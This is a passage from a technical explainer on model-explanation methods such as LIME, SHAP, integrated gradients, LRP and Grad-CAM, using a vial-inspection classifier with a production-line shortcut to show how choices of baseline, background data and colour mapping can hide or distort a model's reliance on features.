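Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied how covering parts of an image affects ResNet-50, a standard image network. When they blacked out square patches, the network's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once they had covered a quarter of the picture, the predictions had little to do with what was still visible. They then computed LIME explanations using eight different cover colours. The top-scoring patches depended heavily on the colour, and those under one colour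 matched those under another only slightly better than random explanations would.

A vision transformer processes an image as a collection of patches, so it can leave some out. Jain and colleagues found that its predictions stayed sensible when it did. ResNet-50 also handled missing patches better after they retrained it on pictures with half of the patches missing. But retraining produces a different model, so a plant that did this would also have to inspect its vials with the retrained model. Otherwise the explanations on file would not describe the model in use.

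Covering a segment with its average colour can also change the picture too little. If the segment is already close to that colour, Garreau and Mardaoui's formula suggests a score near zero even if the segment is important. Suppose the camera on line B produces an evenly darker background, and the model recognises the line by it. A covered background segment would still be dark and even, so LIME could miss the shortcut completely. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly acknowledged that switching segments on and off cannot explain a model that classifies sepia-toned pictures as retro.

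The borders between segments also affect the scores. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a simple detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a certain shape is lit. If the shape lies within one segment, that segment scores about 1. If it spans three segments, each scores about 0.25, because covering any one of them breaks the shape. A long splinter may therefore get weaker colours than a short one for reasons unrelated to the model. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines how the choice of segments affects LIME on document images.

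LIME can also generate impossible samples from tabular data, because it draws each feature independently. For a credit model, it might generate a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The bank has no such customers, so the model was never trained to handle them sensibly, but LIME still uses its output in the fit. *Regional Explanations* (2026) says that ignoring dependencies between features in this way can make explanations inconsistent.

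### Variants

Knab and colleagues sort the many variants of LIME by the problems each one addresses: locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. A variant that solves one of these problems can make another worse.

Several variants of LIME aim to make its explanations more stable. DLIME replaces random samples with clusters of real data, so it gives the same answer every time. GLIME builds the kernel into the sampling, so it draws nearby samples more often instead of giving them more weight afterwards. OptiLIME searches for the kernel width with the best combination of stability and fit. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes this search as running separately for every input. Two vials may then get different particle scores only because OptiLIME chose different widths.

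Stability alone doesn't make an explanation faithful. The calculation for the vial involved no randomness, and there were still two answers.

Other variants use a more flexible formula. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* fits a kind of decision tree, and *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) fits a non-linear regression, which matched the original models more closely than LIME did on diabetes and wine data. For the vial, a formula with a joint term would reproduce all four scores exactly, so the weights would no longer matter. However, a reviewer would have to read a small model instead of one score per feature, which is manageable with two features but much harder with 100 image segments.

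Researchers have also tried to make the samples more realistic. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) tests a method called LILI, which fills hidden segments with photorealistic content, though its rankings are slightly less stable than those of ordinary LIME. Realistic filling keeps the picture closer to the images the network was trained on, but it requires a second model, and what that model puts in the gap affects the scores.

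Ribeiro and colleagues later proposed Anchors, which gives a rule instead of scores. The rule names a few features that almost always keep the prediction the same when the others vary. For the vial, "particle and line B" is such a rule. If half of the samples come from line A, "particle" alone isn't enough, because the model accepts all contaminated vials from that line. This rule shows the model's reliance on the line more plainly than a score of 0.44 does. But if 98% of the samples came from line B, "particle" alone would hold 98% of the time, and a plant that accepted any rule with 95% reliability would get an explanation that doesn't mention the line.

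## How SHAP explains a prediction

LIME's scores for the rejected vial depended on weights that somebody had to choose, and the scores didn't add up to any particular total. SHAP takes its weights from a theorem in game theory, and its scores always add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. But somebody still has to choose the reference, and a poor choice can hide the model's use of a shortcut.

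### Sharing out a profit

Game theorists describe a cooperative game by the value that each possible group of players can produce. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. If two employees produce more profit together than the sum of what each produces alone, it isn't obvious how to divide the extra.

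Lloyd Shapley's answer, from 1953, is to imagine the players arriving one at a time. Each player gets credit for the change in value on their arrival, and the *Shapley value* is a player's average credit over all possible orders of arrival. For player i,

φᵢ = sum over all groups S without i of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here M is the number of players, |S| is the number of players in S, and v(S) is the value that S produces. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

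Shapley's formula has four properties, known as axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the value of the whole group, minus the value of the empty group.
- **Dummy:** a player who never changes the value gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every group get the same score.
- **Linearity:** if we add two games together, each player's scores add up too.

No other formula has all four. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) contains a proof, with a closely related version of symmetry.

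### From players to features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied the formula to machine learning by treating the features as players and the model's output as the value. The empty group's value is a reference output called the *base value*, and the scores account for the difference between it and the model's actual output.

For the vial from line B that contains a particle, the reference is a clean vial from line A. An "absent" feature takes its value from that clean vial. The two features, line and particle, can be added in either order.

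| Order of arrival | Particle adds | Line B adds |
|---|---|---|
| Particle first | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
| Line first | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The two scores add up to 0.80, which is 0.90 minus 0.10. The joint term of 0.30 goes to whichever feature is added second, so each feature gets half of it on average. LIME with equal weights gave the same two scores, but the methods can differ when three or more features act jointly.

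Lundberg and Lee also offered their own uniqueness theorem. They argued that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only SHAP has all three of these properties: the scores add up to the model's output, absent features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination of features.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a counterexample to the theorem. If a model multiplies three features, a method could always add the features in the same order and give the last one all the credit. That method has all three properties, but its scores aren't Shapley values. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) repairs the theorem by also requiring a restricted form of symmetry.

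This gap was easy to close. A more serious limitation is that all of these theorems take the game as given. A model produces an output for a complete input, and a further rule, the *value function*, must define the output when only some of the features are known. Each value function leads to its own unique set of Shapley values.

Lundberg and Lee also tested SHAP against human intuition. In one test, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, but only 2 for a patient with both. They asked 30 people to divide the 2 points between the symptoms. The most common answer was closer to SHAP's, which gives each symptom 1 point, than to LIME's. But the participants already knew how the score worked. A model in which each symptom adds 1 point would get the same SHAP scores for this patient, even though it would give a patient with only a fever a score of 1 instead of 5.

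### Background data

SHAP usually compares an input with a set of examples, the *background data*, instead of a single reference. In the most common version, each score is the average of those we would get by using each example in turn as the reference. The vial's scores depend heavily on which clean vials are in the set.

| Clean vials in the background data | Base value | Particle | Line B |
|---|---|---|---|
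| All from line A | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Half from each line | 0.20 | 0.525 | 0.175 |
| 10% from line A, 90% from line B | 0.28 | 0.585 | 0.035 |
| All from line B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |

Every row uses the same model and vial and adds up to 0.90. The shortcut disappears in the last row, as it did in the first section when the baseline was a clean vial from line B. The third row is perhaps more worrying because it could easily happen by accident. If line B makes 90% of the plant's vials, a random sample of clean vials gives the line a score that most reviewers would ignore.

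A bank explaining a refusal may want to leave out features the applicant can't change, such as age. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that it could do this by choosing a reference that matches the applicant on those features. The explanation then covers only what the applicant could change. This is useful to the applicant, but a reviewer couldn't tell from the same explanation whether the model discriminates by age.

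Scores measured against a reference of all zeros can depend on how the data are encoded, even though zero looks neutral. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a linear model with gender as one of its features. Being male scores zero if men are encoded as 0 and −10 if they are encoded as 1, although the two models give identical predictions. An average reference avoids this, but it describes somebody who is half male and half female.

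### Two ways to leave a feature out

Suppose we know that a vial contains a particle and need to fill in a value for the line. *Interventional* SHAP samples that value from the background data regardless of the particle. *Conditional* SHAP samples it only from vials that contain a particle, which preserves the correlation between particle and line. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

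Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and whose output is just x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The calculation below is for an input where both are 1.

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Output if we know nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
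| Output if we know x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Output if we know x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output if we know both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of x₁** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Score of x₂** | **0** | **0.25** |

Knowing x₂ tells us what x₁ is, so conditional SHAP gives x₂ half of the credit even though the model never uses it. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function rather than the model, and including x₂ changes the output of the conditional value function.

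Suppose there are 200 training vials, 100 contaminated and 100 clean. Of the contaminated vials, 98 come from line B, while the clean ones come equally from both lines. The safe model from the first section, 0.30 + 0.60 (if there is a particle), ignores the line. Both it and the unsafe model give the contaminated vial from line B a score of 0.90.

| | Unsafe model: particle | Unsafe model: line | Safe model: particle | Safe model: line |
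|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Interventional SHAP gives the line no credit in the safe model. Conditional SHAP gives it some credit in both models, so a reviewer would struggle to tell the models apart. Conditional SHAP also gives little weight to contaminated vials from line A, because there are only two of them, and these are exactly the vials that the unsafe model gets wrong.

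### The dispute over the right version

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations. Because these expectations are hard to compute, Lundberg and Lee approximated them by assuming that features are independent, which gives the interventional version. Other researchers then tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation, not the definition, was right. They say an explanation should describe what happens inside a computer, where the inputs cause the output. If we set one input by hand, the others keep their usual distribution, because changing a number in the computer doesn't change the person or vial it describes. In causal inference, setting an input this way is an intervention, and it leads to the interventional formula. The scores then describe only the model, so a high score for income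 doesn't mean that a raise would make the applicant more likely to repay.

They also ran experiments with linear models, where they took the correct score of a feature to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Interventional SHAP came much closer to these scores than conditional SHAP did. This is weak evidence for interventional SHAP, because for a linear model the "correct" score is the interventional Shapley value. The case for interventional SHAP therefore depends on the causal argument.

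Sundararajan and Najmi found further problems with conditional SHAP when it uses the training data directly. If every patient in a table has a unique value for every feature, knowing any one feature identifies the patient, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does. They also trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of its ten features, but conditional SHAP gave non-zero scores to the other seven. In a fairness review, such a score could lead a reviewer to conclude wrongly that a model relies on a feature it ignores.

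The main objection to interventional SHAP is that, like LIME, it relies on the model's outputs for impossible inputs, such as a person with a very large waist and a very low body mass index.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) propose in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice should depend on the purpose. In one experiment, the purpose is to tell a bank's customers how to lower their predicted risk of default. The researchers trained a model on data from the lending site LendingClub and changed each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional scores. This was predictable, because the model was linear and interventional SHAP ranks a linear model's features by exactly this effect.

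Their other experiment favoured conditional SHAP. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response to a drug that depended on 40 of the genes. They then trained a model that tends to use one gene from each correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional scores found more of the 40 genes, because they also gave credit to genes that the model didn't use. That helps a biologist who is looking for genes to test and doesn't care which of them the model uses.

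Conditional scores may also help to uncover hidden discrimination. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years without using body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave credit to the index, because it correlates with features that the model did use, such as waist size. Similarly, conditional SHAP could reveal that a lending model without access to applicants' ethnicity still depends on it indirectly through their postcodes. But the researchers acknowledge that simply checking the correlations could show this too.

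*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) disputes the claim that conditional scores are true only to the data, and suggests splitting each score into a direct effect and an effect through other features. In the example with the copy, x₂ has no direct effect, so all of its 0.25 comes through x₁. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) go further and reject SHAP's usual value function, because they can prove that its scores are sometimes misleading.

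For a review like the one in Annex 22, the interventional version seems the better choice. The reviewer wants to know what the model uses, and interventional SHAP gives zero to any feature that the model ignores. A zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, though, as the background data from line B showed. Conditional SHAP is also harder to carry out, because it requires estimating how every combination of features depends on the others. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) is devoted to that problem.

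### Computing the scores

With M features there are 2^M possible groups. Twenty features give about a million groups, and for each one the model must run once for every example in the background data. An image with 100 segments has about 10^30 groups. In practice, SHAP is therefore a family of algorithms that use different shortcuts.

| Algorithm | Models | What it assumes | Cost of one explanation | Main source of error |
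|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Any | Absent features don't depend on present ones | Often thousands of model runs | Random sampling |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | Decision trees | Counts stored in the tree can replace background data | Low | The layout of the tree |
| TreeSHAP, with background data | Decision trees | Absent features don't depend on present ones | Higher, grows with the background data | A small or lopsided background |
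| DeepSHAP | Neural networks | Scores for each layer can be combined into scores for the network | Low | No general guarantee |
| FastSHAP | Any | A second network can learn to predict the scores | One run, after training | Mistakes of the second network |

**KernelSHAP** is LIME with different weights. Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear fit gives exactly the Shapley values if it has no penalty for length and a group S gets the weight

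(M − 1) / [(number of groups of size |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|)]

With ten features, KernelSHAP gives a group of one or nine a weight of 0.1, and a group of five about 0.0014. It gives the empty and full groups infinite weight, which forces the scores to add up correctly. LIME gives the most weight to samples close to the original input, whereas KernelSHAP gives equal weight to a sample with nine of the ten features and one with a single feature. So SHAP explains one prediction, but it doesn't describe the model's behaviour near that input in LIME's sense.

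The proof assumes that all groups are used, but in practice KernelSHAP samples only some of them. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) measured the resulting error on text classifiers whose scores it can compute almost exactly. In a typical text, KernelSHAP's largest error for any feature was 10 to 43% of the highest score, depending on the collection of texts. For an older sampling method, the range was 16 to 84%. Errors of this size can easily change the order of the top features. More samples would reduce them, but *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) reports that an accurate estimate can take thousands of model runs per input, which is too many for the large image-and-text models it studies.

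Recent methods, such as OddSHAP from *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), get more information from each model run. OddSHAP uses the fact that Shapley values depend only on the difference between the model's output for each group of features and its output for the complement, the group of all the other features. For the vial, the line's score is half of 0.90 − 0.10 (both features against neither) plus half of 0.30 − 0.40 (the line alone against the particle alone), which gives 0.35 again. An algorithm that always runs the model on both groups in a pair can therefore ignore everything else about the value function.

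Another approach, ShaplEIG, chooses each new group based on the results from earlier ones. This needs fewer model runs, but choosing the groups can take hours or days. Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, combined the two ideas and cut the work of choosing groups by a factor of up to 1,634 with no loss of accuracy. On average, their method beats the best fixed sampling schemes in the same total time if one model run takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand runs are enough. With 3,000 runs of a tenth of a second each, the runs alone would take five minutes per prediction, or about 42 hours for 500 test vials. A plant could do that once, during testing, but not for every vial on a production line.

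**TreeSHAP** needs no sampling for models made of decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. The scores for a collection of trees are the sum of the scores for each tree, by the linearity axiom, and the structure of a single tree makes its scores practical to calculate. The original algorithm's running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree, and the square of the depth.

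The most popular version, path-dependent TreeSHAP, needs no background data. When the algorithm reaches a question about an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training examples that went each way. Two trees that give identical predictions can get different explanations, a known flaw of this method that Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) acknowledge in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*.

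The vial model shows how large the difference can be. We can write it as a tree that splits first on the particle or as one that splits first on the line. The scores for the contaminated vial from line B, using the same 200 training vials, are as follows.

| First question in the tree | Particle | Line B |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a particle? | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Is the vial from line B? | 0.21 | 0.14 |

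Both trees compute the same score for every possible vial, but the line gets over four times as much credit in the second tree. In the first tree, the question about the line comes after the one about the particle, and 98 of the 100 vials that reach it on the particle branch come from line B, so averaging over the line changes almost nothing. A reviewer could miss the shortcut just because the training program happened to put the particle question first.

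Using background data with TreeSHAP solves this problem but takes more computation. According to *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), the standard SHAP software limits this version to 100 background examples. If 1% of the clean vials come from line A, a random sample of 100 clean vials has a 37% chance of containing none from that line, in which case the line's score is exactly zero. Newer algorithms make larger samples feasible because their computation grows with the number of predictions plus the number of background examples, rather than with the product of the two. The method in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* works this way but becomes impractical for deep trees, a problem that *WOODELF-HD* (2026) addresses.

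Wettenstein and colleagues sped up the path-dependent version instead. They let every other feature be present with probability p, calculate how much the feature in question adds on average, and average that over all values of p from 0 to 1. For the vial, compared with a clean vial from line A, the line adds 0.20 + 0.30p, which averages to 0.35. For real trees the expression is longer, but evaluating it at eight values of p is enough to match the precision of the computer's arithmetic. In 12 tests on ordinary processors, the method was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as the original TreeSHAP. The maintainers of XGBoost, a widely used library for tree models, have adopted the code. It computes the same path-dependent scores, so the order of the questions in a tree still affects them.

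**DeepSHAP** is for neural networks. It uses simple formulas to compute scores for small components of the network, then passes the scores back layer by layer from the output to the inputs. This is fast, but the result depends on how the network is written. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that multiplies three features, all equal to 1, with a reference of all zeros. Each feature should get 1/3. If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then the result by x₃, DeepSHAP gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it starts with x₂ and x₃, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

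**Learned approximations** shift computation from the explanation to an earlier training stage. FastSHAP trains a second network, the explainer, to predict the scores for any input in a single run. As *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes, the training uses many inputs and random groups of features, and reduces the squared difference between the sum of the explainer's scores for a group and what that group adds to the model's output. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* applies the approach to models that answer questions about images, and *OperatorSHAP* (2026) adapts it to neural operators, which are networks that take whole functions as inputs.

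An explainer is itself a trained model, so it will probably be least accurate for inputs that were rare in its training data. If that data included almost no contaminated vials from line A, the explainer's scores are likely to be less accurate for the cases that matter most for finding the shortcut. Checking the totals would not reveal these errors, because FastSHAP shifts the explainer's scores so that they add up to the right number. An explainer that assigned the line's 0.35 to the particle would still produce the correct total of 0.80.

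## How heat maps of images are made

Most heat-map methods for images use the network's internal calculations, which can be much faster than running the model many times, as LIME and KernelSHAP do. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 27 milliseconds per image for Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method, and about 1.5 seconds for LIME.

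### The plain gradient

Brightening one pixel in the photograph of a vial by a tiny amount can change the reject score. The change in the score divided by the change in brightness is the *gradient* for that pixel. It is positive if brightening the pixel raises the score and negative if it lowers the score. A procedure called backpropagation computes the gradients for all the pixels in a single backward pass through the network, so there is no need to test them one by one.

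*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) turned these gradients into heat maps. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear formula with the gradients as its weights approximates it for images very close to the one being explained.

The gradient therefore shows which pixels would affect the score most if they changed slightly. That can be very different from which pixels produced the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a simple example, which we can apply to the brightness x of a glint on a glass splinter:

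If the score is the smaller of x and 1, the gradient at x = 2 is 0, even though removing the glint (setting x to 0) would lower the score from 1 to 0.

The score is *saturated*, meaning it has reached its ceiling, so small changes to the image no longer affect it. The heat map for a vial with an obvious splinter could therefore be dark at the splinter.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solve this problem by starting from a baseline picture, such as a black one, and fading in the photograph. They average each pixel's gradient along the way and multiply it by the total change in the pixel's value:

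score of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the model, x is the photograph, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the photograph). For the glint, the gradient is 1 as the input rises from 0 to 1, and 0 as it rises from 1 to 2. The average gradient is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole rise in the score.

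As with SHAP, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline. Software approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They recommend checking that the scores add up to roughly the difference in outputs, and using more steps if they don't.

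For the vial formula, integrated gradients give the particle 0.45 and the line 0.35, as SHAP does with the same baseline. But the two methods can give different results. For a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first input, while SHAP divides it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

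Because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a pixel that has the same value in the photograph and the baseline scores zero, however strongly the model relies on it. Choosing a different baseline only changes which pixel values this affects.

| Baseline | What cannot get a score |
|---|---|
| Black picture | Black pixels, such as a dark rubber particle |
| White picture | White pixels, such as a bright glint |
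| Blurred copy of the photograph | Large even areas, such as a darker background on line B |
| Photograph of a clean vial from line B | Anything the two photographs share, such as a code that line B prints on every vial |

With a black baseline, the credit for a black particle goes to other pixels, perhaps those of the bright glass around it. A reviewer might then see a ring of colour around the particle but none on it.

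Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gets a score near zero from the model, such as a black picture or random noise. However, *IG2* (2024) notes that researchers have not agreed on the best baseline. One variant averages the results over many baselines from the training data, much as SHAP does with background data. This keeps the method from completely ignoring any one colour, but the scores then depend on which pictures are in the set.

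The route from baseline to photograph is also a choice. A straight line from a black baseline passes through dimmed copies of the photograph, which may look unlike anything in the training data. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), scores computed along other routes still add up to the same total, but interchangeable pixels may no longer get equal scores.

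### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps tend to look grainy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (*SmoothGrad*, 2017) found that a pixel's gradient can differ sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Their method adds random noise to copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy, and averages the maps. They suggest noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

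SmoothGrad's developers judged the results by eye, which is weak evidence of faithfulness. They acknowledge that the grainy map might be the accurate one, because scattered pixels may really matter to the network. Sarpong and Commey point out that the SmoothGrad average is the exact gradient of a different model, whose output for a picture is the original model's average output over noisy copies of that picture. If the software takes absolute values before averaging, the result isn't the gradient of any such smoothed model.

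The noise can also push pixels outside the valid range, making some darker than black or brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies this as a source of the graininess that remains after smoothing. SmoothGrad does little about saturation. If the score stays at its ceiling for all the noisy copies, the average gradient is still zero.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share of the score, called *relevance*, among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit with a relevance of 0.8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs get 0.6 and 0.2. The total should stay the same at every layer, so the pixel scores should add up to the model's output.

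The simple rule assigns very large relevances when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit received 3 and −2.9, the sum is only 0.1, and the inputs get 30 and −29 times the unit's relevance. A variant called the epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator to prevent this, but some relevance is lost. The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions, which produces cleaner maps but biases them towards evidence in favour of the output.

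LRP has no explicit baseline, but its simple rule still gives black pixels no relevance if black is encoded as 0, because they then contribute nothing to the first layer.

The result can also depend on how the network is written, as with DeepSHAP. Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that produce the same output for every input but subtract 1 at different stages, and LRP produced different explanations for them. However, Sarpong and Commey say that standard LRP rules avoid this problem for certain types of network. Gradients never have this problem, because they depend only on the function the network computes.

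### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works with a layer deep inside the network instead of the pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, called *feature maps*. Each has high values where the network has detected a certain pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine these grids in two steps:

αₖ = average over all cells (i, j) of ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

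heat map = ReLU(sum over k of αₖ × Aᵏ)

Here y is the score for the class in question, Aᵏ is feature map number k, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first formula measures how much the score would rise, on average, if a pattern were slightly stronger. The second adds up the feature maps, using these averages as weights. The following example has two feature maps with four cells each.

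| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1, high at bright specks | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Feature map 2, high on smooth glass | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.25 |
| Weighted sum | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

The smooth glass lowered the reject score, but the map doesn't show this because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. The map's scores therefore don't add up to the model's output. Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU because they wanted only evidence in favour of a class, and they found that without it the maps sometimes highlighted other objects too.

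Averaging can also hide a pattern. If the reject score rises with bright specks in the liquid but falls with bright specks on the rim, the two effects may cancel out and give the pattern a weight of zero. A variant called HiResCAM skips the averaging for this reason.

The grid is very coarse. It had 14 × 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and several newer networks end in a 7 × 7 grid. In a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell of a 7 × 7 grid is 32 pixels wide. If a vial 45 mm tall fills the height of the picture, each cell is over 6 mm high, far larger than most particles an inspector looks for.

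### What changes with transformers

Researchers developed most of these methods for convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. Many newer image models are transformers, which use a process called attention to combine information from different patches. Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods on eight networks of both kinds, using 1,000 photographs. The table shows how often the brightest point of the map fell inside a box around the object. A random point would land there about 61% of the time.

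| Method | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Swin-B (transformer) | EfficientViT-B2 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 82% | 65% | 62% | 66% |
| Integrated gradients | 92% | 64% | 66% | 90% |
| SmoothGrad | 97% | 85% | 79% | 92% |
| LRP with rules for attention | – | 83% | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | 98% | 93% | 100% | 55% |

The gradient methods run on any of these networks, but on ViT and Swin the first two do barely better than picking a random point. Grad-CAM works well on both but fails on EfficientViT, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation and spreads information across the whole grid.

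These percentages don't measure faithfulness, because a model may rely on the background. The box test is also too easy. In *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), a fixed blob that didn't depend on the photograph got a near-perfect score, because most objects are large and central. A stricter measure in the benchmark is the share of a map's total brightness that falls inside the object's exact outline. On Swin, Grad-CAM scored 51% by this measure, compared with 18% for a random map. On EfficientViT it scored only 27%.

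Still, a method that worked on an old network may not work on a new one. In the benchmark, the methods' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.35 between pairs of networks, where 1 would mean the same order. A plant that replaces its convolutional network with a transformer should test its heat maps again.

LRP has the most trouble with transformers because it needs a rule for every type of operation. If a rule is missing, the software may fall back on ordinary gradients. According to *HiLRP*, this made the total relevance in five newer networks fall to zero or grow several times over, while the maps still highlighted the object. The paper proposes rules for four basic operations that can be combined to build most forms of attention.

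Even among suitable rules, the one that better accounts for the model's score may not be the one that better highlights objects. In one of the paper's tests, its preferred rule for attention kept 82% of the relevance and an earlier rule kept only 29%, but on ViT the earlier rule highlighted objects better.

*Revisiting LRP* (2025) found that the heat map also depends on whether LRP passes relevance through the information transformers add about each patch's position. Earlier versions did not, and their maps concentrated on a few patches. The relevance that flows through the position information tends to cover the whole object.

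### From scores to colours

All of these methods produce numbers, which software then turns into a picture. Smilkov and colleagues found that the choice of colours, which comes after several other choices, can have a large effect on the impression a map gives.

**Colour channels and signs.** A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, so the software has to combine three scores into one. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value. Absolute values often give clearer pictures, because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one have gradients with opposite signs. But they give the same colour to a patch that raised the reject score and one that lowered it. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the signs for a model that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, showing positive scores in green and negative scores in red. The edges of the lesions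 were positive and their interiors negative, which absolute values would not have shown.

A few pixels often have far higher scores than the others, which would leave the rest of the map almost black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore clip the scores at the 99th percentile, which gives the top 500 or so pixels in a 224 × 224 picture the same colour. A particle a few pixels wide may then look no brighter than a reflection with a tenth of its score.

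**Rescaling.** Software often rescales the scores so that the brightest point of every map is 1, and the map then no longer shows how strong the response was. Suppose two vials have the following integrated gradients for three areas, compared with a baseline that scores 0.10.

| | Vial 1: raw | Vial 1: rescaled | Vial 2: raw | Vial 2: rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neck | 0.008 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
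| Shoulder | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Base | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reject score** | **0.11** | | **0.90** | |

The model accepts the first vial and rejects the second, but their heat maps are identical. The neck changed the first vial's score by less than a hundredth, yet rescaling still shows it at full brightness. Rescaling also explains how the faulty LRP maps could look normal, since even scores that add up to zero can have a largest value. Saturation makes the problem worse, because if the gradient at an obvious splinter is close to zero, rescaling can make faint noise elsewhere the most striking part of the map. Using one fixed scale for all vials would prevent this, but weak maps would then look almost blank.

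Software enlarges Grad-CAM's grid of 49 numbers to cover the whole photograph and blends neighbouring cells. The blending produces smooth outlines that look far more precise than the original grid.

**Colours and overlay.** Red and blue have no fixed meaning. In a single figure, Selvaraju and colleagues showed evidence for a class in red on their Grad-CAM maps and in blue on maps made by covering parts of the picture. Some software multiplies the scores by the photograph's pixel values, which makes the map look sharper. However, an edge in the photograph can then appear in the map even if the scores have none, and a black object encoded as 0 never shows up in the map.

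### Where, but not what

Suppose the heat map of a rejected vial has a bright patch on the neck, where there is a crack, a reflection from the lamp and a code that only line B prints. Only the crack is a good reason to reject the vial, but the same patch would be bright whichever of the three the model responded to.

Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem. Their map for a photograph of a "tiger cat" clearly marked the cat, but didn't show why the network had chosen that kind of cat. They combined Grad-CAM with a finer method, guided backpropagation, which brought out the stripes and pointed ears. But guided backpropagation is doubtful, because its maps hardly change when researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers.

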